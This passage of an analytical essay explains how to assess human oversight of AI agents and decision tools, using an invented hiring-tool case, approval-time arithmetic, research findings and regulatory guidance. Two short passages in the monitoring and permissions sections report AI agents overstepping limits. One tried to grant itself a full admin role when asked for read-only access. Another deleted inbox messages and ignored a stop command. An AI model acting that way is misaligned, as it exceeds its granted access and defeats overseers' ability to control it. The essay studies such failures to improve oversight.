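Better wording could help with the second problem. "Send invitation to 14 applicants; you cannot recall it" tells a recruiter more than the name of a command. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, recommends making it clearer whether an action is reversible. It also warns designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because the user may just be tired. If the interview agent stopped asking about emails after a recruiter had approved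 50 of them, it could permanently stop seeking her approval because of temporary fatigue.

### Approving only what nobody can undo

At 20 seconds per approval, the time needed in the invented case is easy to calculate:

- **Every action:** 300 × 20 seconds = 6,000 seconds, or 100 minutes a day.
- **Only the 5% that nobody can undo:** 15 × 20 seconds = 300 seconds, or 5 minutes a day.

Over 20 working days, approving every action would take the recruiters more than 33 hours, over half of the 60 hours they have for checking rejections. Approving only the irreversible actions would take 1 hour and 40 minutes. Even at two minutes each, approving them would take only half an hour a day.

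A share of 5% is not unusually low. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed almost a million actions by its customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. The figure is approximate because the company's own AI model judged the actions from limited context.

However, this design protects applicants only if it recognises the 15 actions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested a system in which a language model sorts an agent's tools by their consequences, such as spending money or deleting something. When a simulated user prohibited a category, the system failed to stop 14% of the tools in that category and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to a person reduced the share of prohibited tools it missed to 11% but raised unnecessary prompts to 7%.

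The test deliberately included difficult tools, so an ordinary workplace might see fewer errors. But the same rates would change the calculation considerably.

| Design | Prompts a day | Time a day | Irreversible actions a month that nobody sees first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 300 | 100 minutes | 0 |
| Approve 5%, with perfect sorting | 15 | 5 minutes | 0 |
| Approve 5%, with 14% missed and 4% flagged wrongly | About 24 | About 8 minutes | About 42 |
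| The same, with uncertain cases sent to a person | About 33 | About 11 minutes | About 33 |

The provider therefore has to prove, above all, that the system rarely treats an irreversible action as reversible. The assessor needs to test this on actions known to be irreversible, because a system that called every action reversible would still have an overall accuracy of 95%. If the system correctly identifies all 300 irreversible actions in the test, its true miss rate is probably below 1%. For this employer, that would still mean up to three unseen irreversible actions a month.

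The sorting must also depend on what an action does in each case. Yan's system used only a tool's general description, but "send email" may deliver a test message to a colleague or a rejection to an applicant. The assessor should test the same tool with different recipients and contents, and repeat each case. When Yan had the system classify ten difficult tools ten times each, it gave five of them different action labels on different runs.

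An action should count as reversible only if someone has successfully reversed it. The employer may be able to restore a deleted interview slot from a backup, but not if another department has taken the room. A series of reversible steps can also have an irreversible result, so the test set needs sequences of actions like the one that revealed the applicant's disability.

Finally, recruiters may not decide more carefully just because they get fewer prompts, so the assessor should plant some wrong invitations among the 15 daily prompts and count how many the recruiters stop.

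### Checking before mistakes become expensive

Some mistakes are reversible but take a lot of work to repair. If the interview agent reads the wrong calendar on Monday morning, someone may have to rearrange the whole week. Checking only at the end lets one such error spoil every later step, but it wastes time to check after each one.

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) treats the timing of users' checks on an agent's work as a scheduling problem. When people find a wrong result, they usually go back through the agent's steps to locate the first error, tell the agent how to correct it, and wait while it redoes the rest. The expected time spent checking and correcting a stretch of work is therefore the time needed to confirm the result, plus the chance of an error at each step multiplied by the time needed to find the error and redo the work. An algorithm works backwards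 from the last step to find the checkpoints that minimize the total expected time.

In a test with 48 people, 81% preferred these intermediate checks to one check at the end, and tasks took 13.54% less time. The agent was simulated, and its errors were set in advance. The method minimises time rather than harm, so an employer would still have to add a check before every irreversible action. It also assumes that people recognise an error when they see one, but in the team's earlier study, eight participants failed to identify an existing error in five of 40 trials.

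### Limits set in advance

Limiting an agent's permissions spares people many decisions. If the employer had given the interview agent access to calendars but not to health information, the agent could not have told the panel about the wheelchair. According to Anthropic, isolating an agent from the rest of a computer is safe but takes a lot of work, because someone has to configure each new capability.

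People do not necessarily set firm limits when they get the chance. In the main experiment, Yan asked 113 people in the United States who don't work in software to supervise a simulated agent through 18 scripted actions representing one day. Eleven actions belonged to the task, while seven went beyond it, for example by reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved every action. Another saw only the ten actions an AI model had flagged, including all seven that went too far. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

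The group with rules blocked about 40% of the excessive actions, compared with 60% for those who had to approve each action and 54% for those who relied on the model's flags. Participants in the rules group had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. They felt no less in control than the other groups.

Recruitment for the experiment was partly non-random, since some later participants could only join the group with rules. Actions outside the task may also be welcome, and all 31 people in that group who were asked about an unrequested call to the airport approved it. Despite these limits, the result gives assessors a reason not to accept a settings page as evidence of control. They should check how many of the rules actually affect what the agent does.

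Even a firm limit may permit more than anyone intended. Salerno and colleagues distinguish what an agent is technically allowed to do from what the user wanted. In one incident at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it tried to assign a role with full administrative control, which the automated check blocked. In the hiring case, an agent with permission to email applicants could ask about their family plans without breaking any technical rule. The employer therefore has to limit the purpose and content of messages as well as access to the mail program.

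### Monitoring and interruption

Experienced users tend to let the agent act without approving each action and to intervene when something goes wrong. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (the stretches of work between the agent's starting and stopping), compared with 5% for new users.

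This may be a sign of active monitoring, as the company believes, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. The study also doesn't show how many necessary interruptions they missed. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical information or correct something (32% of interruptions), while 17% of interruptions were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

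Monitoring is probably easier in software development than in hiring, because a programmer can run the code to see whether it works, while a recruiter can't tell from a calendar entry whether the agent invited the right person. The longest 0.1% of turns in the study also grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 by January 2026, and few people can watch attentively for that long.

An agent can reduce the burden by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may not ask at the right moments. An assessor could give the interview agent 20 ambiguous instructions, such as to invite "Alex" when two applicants have that name, and count how often it asks before sending anything.

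The stop function has to work even if the agent does not cooperate. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her inbox and did not stop when told to. Assessors should test the stop function by counting the actions the agent completes after someone presses stop. An agent that acts every two seconds will complete five more actions during a ten-second delay.

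### Review afterwards

Reviewing finished work fits easily into a normal day and is often enough if people can still correct the result. But reviewers may become less thorough over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and their comments on specific lines fell by 22%.

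Better code from the agents may explain the change, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. The submissions did not become smaller, so size does not explain it. Reviewers had not become more lenient in general, since approval of code written by people fell in the same projects. To tell whether the code has improved or reviewers are approving it out of habit, an employer can have a second person recheck a random sample each month without knowing the first verdict.

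Reviewers also need a record of what happened. Only 20% of the developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues logged or audited agents' actions. Even a log may not be enough, because some errors can't be detected from the log alone. Li and colleagues give the example of a paper that cites a nonexistent source. Its bibliography entry looks the same as one for a real source, so a checker has to search the literature. Likewise, if the interview agent records "certificate confirmed", the reviewer should look up some of the certificates in the register.

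### Levels of agent autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels based on the user's role. The examples come from the invented hiring case.

| User's role | Example |
|---|---|
| Operator | The recruiter arranges the interviews and asks the agent for help with single steps |
| Collaborator | The recruiter and the agent plan and share the work, and either can take over |
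| Consultant | The agent leads, but asks the recruiter about priorities and preferences |
| Approver | The agent works alone and asks only about important actions or when it gets stuck |
| Observer | The agent does everything, and the recruiter can watch and stop it |

This scale distinguishes several ways of working with an agent before it runs almost by itself, unlike the catalogue's four levels of system autonomy. It also reflects the essay's main argument that autonomy is a deliberate design decision and does not follow automatically from capability. For example, an employer can use a very capable agent but keep the recruiter as its operator.

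When Wu and colleagues tried the labels in a pilot survey, participants found them difficult and slow to interpret, so the final survey used a simple scale from close supervision to independent work. In that survey, autonomy varied far more between developers than between kinds of task. Two recruiters could therefore use the same agent at different levels, so an assessor should determine the level from each person's logs rather than from the product brochure.

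### What official guidance asks for

Singapore's infocommunications and media regulator, IMDA, has published a governance framework specifically for AI agents. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a notice from the digital ministry, MDDI, presents it as the first comprehensive guide for companies that deploy agents. IMDA advises organisations to define checkpoints that require human approval, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions, to audit human oversight regularly, and to settle responsibilities internally and with outside vendors.

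This is close to the second design in the approval calculation, and regular audits are the right addition. In the hiring case, an audit would have to check both whether the agent reaches the checkpoints it should and whether the recruiters catch mistakes there.

People in Europe disagree about how to prove that an agent meets Article 14 of the AI Act. Sirkkavaara, who offers an open-source tool for this purpose, argues that checking the model before use is not enough, because an agent can cause harm through actions that nobody tested. Sirkkavaara therefore wants the system to record, for each consequential action, whether it allowed the action, refused it or passed it to a person, and why. Remy Wehrung replies that the design comes first, and asks why anyone gave one agent permission to read, export and delete data. Wehrung compares this to banking, where regulators rely on clear responsibilities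 and audits of critical actions without watching every keystroke.

Sirkkavaara answers that banks score every transaction for fraud and send only a few to a person. Without records of what the agent did, a provider's justification of its design is only the provider's statement about itself. Wehrung eventually describes the two kinds of evidence as layers of the same system.

Neither of them calls for a person to approve every action, and Article 14 requires only effective oversight of the system. Anthropic similarly argues against rules that prescribe approval of each action, and favors assessing whether people can monitor and intervene effectively. Anthropic sells agents and so benefits from this position, but the experiments on approval support it.

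The case for recording every consequential action is much stronger, because without these records an assessor can't find out what an agent did with its permissions. But judging each action separately would miss the problem in Sirkkavaara's own example, where reading, exporting and deleting each look acceptable. The records have to show the sequence of actions, and someone or something has to examine it as a whole.

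Approval records should also show what the person knew. In the post *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, Phiri (2026) points out that many organisations can prove that someone overrode a system, but not what that person saw. A reply to the post raises the question of whether the action could still be reversed when the person decided. For the interview agent, each approval record should therefore contain the text of the prompt, the message and recipient, the preceding steps, and the times at which the recruiter decided and the email was sent. Both times are needed because a decision made after the email was sent is not an approval.

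## Reaching a verdict and keeping it current

An assessment produces different kinds of findings, such as a legal classification, a number of minutes, a share of errors caught and a drop in skill. Before the tests start, the client needs to agree to the pass marks and to the rule for deciding from these findings whether people may use the system.

### Criteria that nothing can offset

To test whether a criterion is necessary, the assessor can imagine a system that fails it but does perfectly on everything else, and ask whether people would be left unprotected. If nobody can stop the hiring tool, well-trained recruiters can do little when it starts rejecting everyone from one college. But if applicants need four clicks instead of two to find the complaints form, good reviewers can still correct most mistakes.

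For a system with a high protection requirement, this leaves a short list of necessary criteria:

- The use is lawful.
- Someone has the power to override and stop the system, and the organisation can manage without it.
- At least one person understands its weaknesses and answers for its effects.
- Overseers catch the agreed share of errors, and keep the skill they need to do so.
- The system does not manipulate people, and they can refuse it or stop using it at a reasonable cost.

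Other criteria are a matter of degree, such as how clear the information is, how quickly complaints get an answer, how many correct outputs the overseers overturn and how much time they have per case. Time matters because hurried people miss errors, so if the recruiters caught nearly all errors in six minutes, there would be little point in requiring ten.

In Poretschkin and colleagues' catalogue, strengths also cannot offset a serious weakness, because one unacceptable risk in any area with a medium or high protection requirement rules out the verdict "trustworthy". The catalogue makes an allowance for unavoidable conflicts between areas, but only for smaller risks. This allowance would not cover an employer that justifies its recruiters' lack of time by saying that more time would slow down hiring, since speed is not one of the six areas.

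### Why a weighted score can hide a missing stop function

The alternative is to score each criterion, multiply each score by a weight and add up the results. Suppose there are ten equally weighted criteria and the pass mark is 75 out of 100. A tool that scores 90 on nine of them and zero on the tenth, its stop function, gets 81 and passes.

Changing the weights doesn't help much. If the other criteria average *S* and the pass mark is *P*, a zero on a criterion with weight *w* causes a failure only if:

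*w > 1 − P ÷ S*

With these figures, the stop function would need more than a sixth of the total weight. At most five criteria can have that much, so with ten criteria a provider could leave out at least one of the others and still pass.

Minimum thresholds avoid this, but an adequate system can miss one through bad luck in testing. If it has a 5% chance of missing each of ten independent thresholds, it has about a 40% chance of missing at least one. This is a good reason to keep the list of necessary criteria short. Scores are still useful for comparing systems that have met all the minimums.

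A scheme can also have grades without letting strength on one criterion offset failure on another. Under *Scoring & Implementation*, guidance from the UK's environment department, Defra, an organisation reaches a level only if it meets every criterion at that level and all the levels below.

### Setting the pass mark from the harm left over

Whether a pass mark of 80% is strict enough depends on how many errors the system makes. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The calculation of a pass mark should therefore start with the harm that remains after people have checked the output.

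Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *H* the share of those errors that overseers catch, and *r* the largest share of wrong results that may remain. The remaining share is *e(1 − H)*, so the pass mark is:

*H ≥ 1 − r ÷ e*

Someone has to choose and defend *r*. In the invented hiring case, independent readers could recheck rejections from before the tool was introduced, when fewer people applied and recruiters had time to read the files. Suppose they find that 2% were wrong. The employer and its works council then agree that the tool must not leave applicants worse off than they were before, which allows 18 wrong rejections in 900.

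| Wrong recommendations | Share that recruiters must catch |
|---|---|
| 10% (90 of 900) | 80% |
| 5% (45 of 900) | 60% |
| 2% (18 of 900) | None |

A customary 70% threshold would be too lenient in the first row and too strict in the second. Recruiters are still needed in the last row, because an average can mask a high error rate in one group. If 12 of the 18 remaining errors affected the 100 applicants with career gaps, 12% of that group would wrongly lose their chance. The limit should therefore apply to each such group as well as to all applicants together.

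Past practice is only a starting point. If it was bad, or if a mistake leads to an arrest rather than a lost interview, *r* has to be lower.

The pass mark also has to allow for chance. With 40 seeded errors and a pass mark of 60%, the 95% confidence interval lies entirely above the mark if the recruiters catch 31 or more, and entirely below it if they catch 17 or fewer. A result from 18 to 30 calls for a larger test. Where the protection requirement is high, the employer should have to show a clear pass.

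People can also catch an error too late to prevent its harm. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends measuring the quality of interventions and the recovery afterwards, as well as detection, time and mental load. If a recruiter overturns a wrong rejection after someone else has taken the job, the assessor should count the error as a miss.

### The verdict on the hiring tool

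The verdict on the invented tool fits on a page.

| | Finding | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal class | High-risk under the AI Act, whose oversight duties start in December 2027 at the earliest; the GDPR's limits on automated decisions apply now | A legal basis and safeguards for rejections that nobody meaningfully reviews | Employer has shown neither |
| Protection requirement | High | Measured results as well as documents | Determines the tests |
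| Workload | 4 minutes per recommended rejection | 10 minutes, unless a test shows that less is enough | Failed |
| Hit rate | 14 of 40 seeded errors, or 35% | 60%, with a clear margin | Clearly failed |
| Retained skill | Recruiters' score fell 8 points more than the comparison group's | A difference of less than 5 points | Failed |
| Stop function | The button works, but a month without the tool would leave 840 applications unread | A successful week without the tool | Not shown |

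The employer should stop using the tool to recommend rejections at its present volume and staffing. About 29 people a month wrongly lose their chance of a job, 11 more than the agreed limit. The assessor would approve this use if the employer and the provider met the following conditions:

- The recruiters have 150 hours a month for reviews, or the employer reduces the number of reviews to fit the hours they have.
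- They catch at least 31 of 40 new seeded errors during normal work.
- They work without the tool for four weeks, after which their unaided score is less than five points further below its baseline than the comparison group's.
- The employer gets through a week with the tool switched off.
- It shows a legal basis for any rejection that nobody meaningfully reviews, and offers a review by a person to everyone the tool recommended rejecting.
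- It rereads past rejections of applicants with career gaps or foreign certificates.

New evidence about the tool could also change the verdict. If a large random sample of real recommendations showed that no more than 2% were wrong, both overall and in each group, the condition about seeded errors would no longer be needed to stay within the limit, but the other conditions would remain.

Someone must be responsible for meeting each condition. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* describes the division of responsibility for automation bias between providers and deployers as asymmetric, so each could easily wait for the other to act. Here the provider has to remove the preselected "reject", and the employer has to provide the staff hours. Poretschkin and colleagues also want someone in the organisation with the authority to confirm the result and take responsibility for the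 remaining risk. That should be the head of personnel, or whoever can pay for more recruiters, because a recruiter who signed would be accepting blame for a workload that someone else had set.

### When oversight fails its test

An employer can do harm if, after a result like this, it keeps the tool and the recruiters as they are and still calls the recruiters a safeguard. Green (2022) explains why in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*.

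Green surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of algorithms in government. Green argues that most of the research suggests people cannot reliably provide this oversight, so the policies make bad systems look acceptable. Because a person makes the final decision, an agency may use an algorithm it could not defend on its own merits, and when the algorithm fails, the agency and the vendor can blame that person.

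Green wants to reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify the choice in writing and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. Without sufficient evidence of both, the agency could not use the algorithm. The justification would then need public review and approval. Oversight could not justify using an algorithm that violates fundamental rights or is poorly suited to the decision. Green doesn't conclude that governments should let algorithms decide without oversight, or that they should never use algorithms.

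The first stage would also work for a private employer, which could run a seeded-error test on old applications before buying the hiring tool. Public approval is harder to transfer, because a company has no voters, and a works council represents the recruiters but not the applicants.

European law does not go as far as Green's proposal. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, thought it would go too far to interpret the draft AI Act as requiring empirical tests of oversight. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine from the same period, *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, called for the law to include such a requirement.

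Laux supports much of Green's approach but cautions that a written justification can create an illusion of certainty when people disagree about what oversight should achieve. People easily agree that it should prevent deaths and injuries, but not on what a fair outcome is. For example, an employer could prove that its recruiters make hiring "fair" by choosing the definition of fairness that they already meet.

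### Oversight designed around distrust

Laux proposes building institutions on the assumption that overseers will fail. The idea comes from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that democracies earn trust by institutionalising distrust, for example through regular elections and independent courts. Laux applies it both to people who can influence a decision as it is made and to those who can only correct it later, such as auditors and appeal bodies. Either group may lack competence or have the wrong incentives.

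| Laux's principle | What it could mean in the hiring case |
|---|---|
| Justification | The employer shows that its recruiters catch enough errors |
| Periodical mandates | A new assessor takes over after a fixed term |
| Collective decisions | Several people judge the doubtful cases |
| Limited competence of institutions | Nobody reviews complaints about their own decisions |
| Justiciability and accountability | Rejected applicants can appeal and hold someone liable |
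| Transparency | The employer publishes how the review works and how well |

Laux developed these principles mainly for public bodies and acknowledges that they can conflict. Whether collective decisions are better depends on the size of the group and how accurate each member is. Laux notes that two people are almost always too few to improve a decision by pooling their judgements and suggests adding a third. But if recruiters each miss most errors, a majority vote among them can catch fewer errors than one of them alone. A panel may still protect against one member's bad motives.

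### Is imperfect oversight better than none?

Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, accept that overseers may rely too much on AI and lack the time or knowledge to challenge it, but still consider oversight preferable as an extra safeguard, at least from a regulator's point of view. They also argue that people bring empathy to decisions. A teacher who learns that a failing student is looking after siblings can extend a deadline, while a rigid rule would penalise the student. A recruiter with enough time could show the same understanding about a career gap. Laux also maintains that distrust of overseers does not justify removing human control.

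This reply and Green's argument are easier to reconcile once it is clear that they make different comparisons. If the employer is keeping the tool, the recruiters help, because without them all 45 of the people it wrongly recommends rejecting each month would be rejected. But an employer deciding whether to use the tool at all has to compare the 29 errors that remain with the number it would make without the tool. Green worries that people will treat "better than no oversight" as an answer to whether the tool should be used at all.

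The old files suggest that recruiters made 18 errors for every 900 rejections, but they had fewer applications to read then. At today's volume, they might make more errors without the tool than with it. The employer could find out by having independent readers recheck the rejections from its week without the tool.

### What the employer can do instead

The following table compares the employer's options at ten minutes per application, assuming that a third of the 900 applicants the tool would reject lack a licence that the job legally requires.

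| Option | What changes | Reading time per month |
|---|---|---|
| Proper review | Recruiters read all 900 recommended rejections | 150 hours |
| Redesign | The provider reduces the tool's errors or makes them easier to spot | Depends on a new test |
| Narrower use | The tool handles 480 applications and recommends rejecting 360; people read those 360 and the 720 applications it doesn't handle | 180 hours |
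| Different safeguard | A simple rule rejects the 300 applicants without the licence, and recruiters read the other 600 recommended rejections | 100 hours |
| No deployment | People read all 1,200 applications | 200 hours |

The tool now seems to save the employer 140 hours a month, because the recruiters spend 60 hours instead of 200. With proper review it would save 50 hours, which may not justify the tool's price. Narrower use would take even more time than proper review, though it would keep the recruiters in practice. The licence rule is the cheapest option in the table, but the employer would still need a legal basis for it under the GDPR.

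Better oversight isn't always an option. According to The Parliament Magazine, the self-driving car in the 2018 Uber crash alerted its driver only 0.2 seconds before the collision. No training would enable a person to take over in that time, so the choice was between redesigning the car, limiting where it could drive and keeping it off the road. Gaube and colleagues consider it an open question what should happen when effective oversight is infeasible. An assessor should rule out deployment if no available option brings the harm below the agreed limit.

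### Conflicts with accuracy, speed and privacy

Poretschkin and colleagues discuss software for assessing creditworthiness, where even experts may be unable to interpret a reliable model. They think it may be right to accept a somewhat less accurate model that people can understand. The same could be true in hiring. Suppose a simpler version of the tool is wrong in 6% of its recommendations instead of 5%, but recruiters catch 70% of its errors because they can see the reason for each rejection. About 16 wrong rejections a month would remain instead of 29. The assessor therefore has to compare the results after review, not just the models' accuracy.

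Proper review takes 90 more hours a month than the recruiters now have. If it raised their hit rate to 31 in 40, they would rescue about 19 more people, with just under five hours of extra work for each. The employer may find the extra staff time expensive, but it can't claim that better oversight is impossible.

Privacy is harder to reconcile with testing. To find out whether wrong rejections fall mainly on disabled applicants, the assessor needs to know who is disabled, and many applicants will not have disclosed this. Fictitious applications avoid most of this problem. Logging how many errors each recruiter misses is also a form of surveillance, so it may be better to show managers only the team's results.

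Human control can weaken security, because ways to intervene in a system may also be ways to manipulate it. For example, a recruiter who can reinstate any applicant could use that power to help a friend. The remedy is to let recruiters keep the power, but record who reinstated whom and check a sample.

### The assessor's independence

Providers that assess themselves have an interest in the result, and outside assessors may have one too. Laux warns that auditors may be lenient with powerful clients to get repeat commissions, and suggests rotating auditors. However, a new auditor must first gain experience. One compromise would be to keep an assessor for three rounds, then have them pass the test files and baselines to a successor.

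Laux also suggests letting oversight bodies of similar technical competence compete. This could improve their methods, but if clients choose freely, competition could equally reward the most lenient body. To reduce that risk, the contract should specify that the fee does not depend on the result, that the provider does not see the seeded errors beforehand, and that the assessor does not sell the training the verdict recommends.

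### When to assess again

Overseers' behaviour can change even when the system doesn't. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study of judges in Kentucky who adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their earlier habits. A single test soon after a system's introduction could therefore mislead.

There is no agreed interval for repeating the tests. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* leaves open whether a system update or a change of staff should lead to a new one. Defra recommends a full reassessment every quarter, monthly checks of the most important points, and an unscheduled assessment after a significant advance in AI. A full assessment every quarter would be a heavy burden for two recruiters, but a few hidden seeded errors each week would show whether their hit rate was falling.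 The employer could agree on triggers like these for everything else:

| Event | Trigger in the hiring case | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | Any change to the model, its training data or its instructions | The tool's error rate and the seeded-error test |
| Rise in volume | 10% more reviews than in the last test | The workload calculation, then the hit rate |
| Change of staff | One new recruiter | That person's seeded-error and unaided skill tests |
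| Pattern of complaints | Three justified complaints of the same kind in a month | A search of earlier rejections and a test with errors of that kind |

A rise in volume is the easiest of these to overlook, because nobody has to decide on it. Green cites tight schedules and large numbers of cases as reasons why oversight fails, in a comment reported in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

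A model update needs a new test even when it improves the tool, because people find rare errors harder to notice. A provider that updates its model every week can't repeat the full test each time. The assessor could run the same applications through the old and new versions and repeat the full test only if more than an agreed share of the recommendations change. Some of the applications should be new each time, or the provider may tune the tool to the test.

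*AI and Human Oversight* (2025) recommends adjusting the level of oversight as a system or its risks change. This can also mean less oversight. If the hiring tool's error rate stayed well below the limit in every group for two years, the employer could reasonably ask to review fewer rejections.

When something triggers a reassessment, the employer should return to the last arrangement that passed until the new result is available. After a model update, the employer can do this only if the provider has kept the previous version available.
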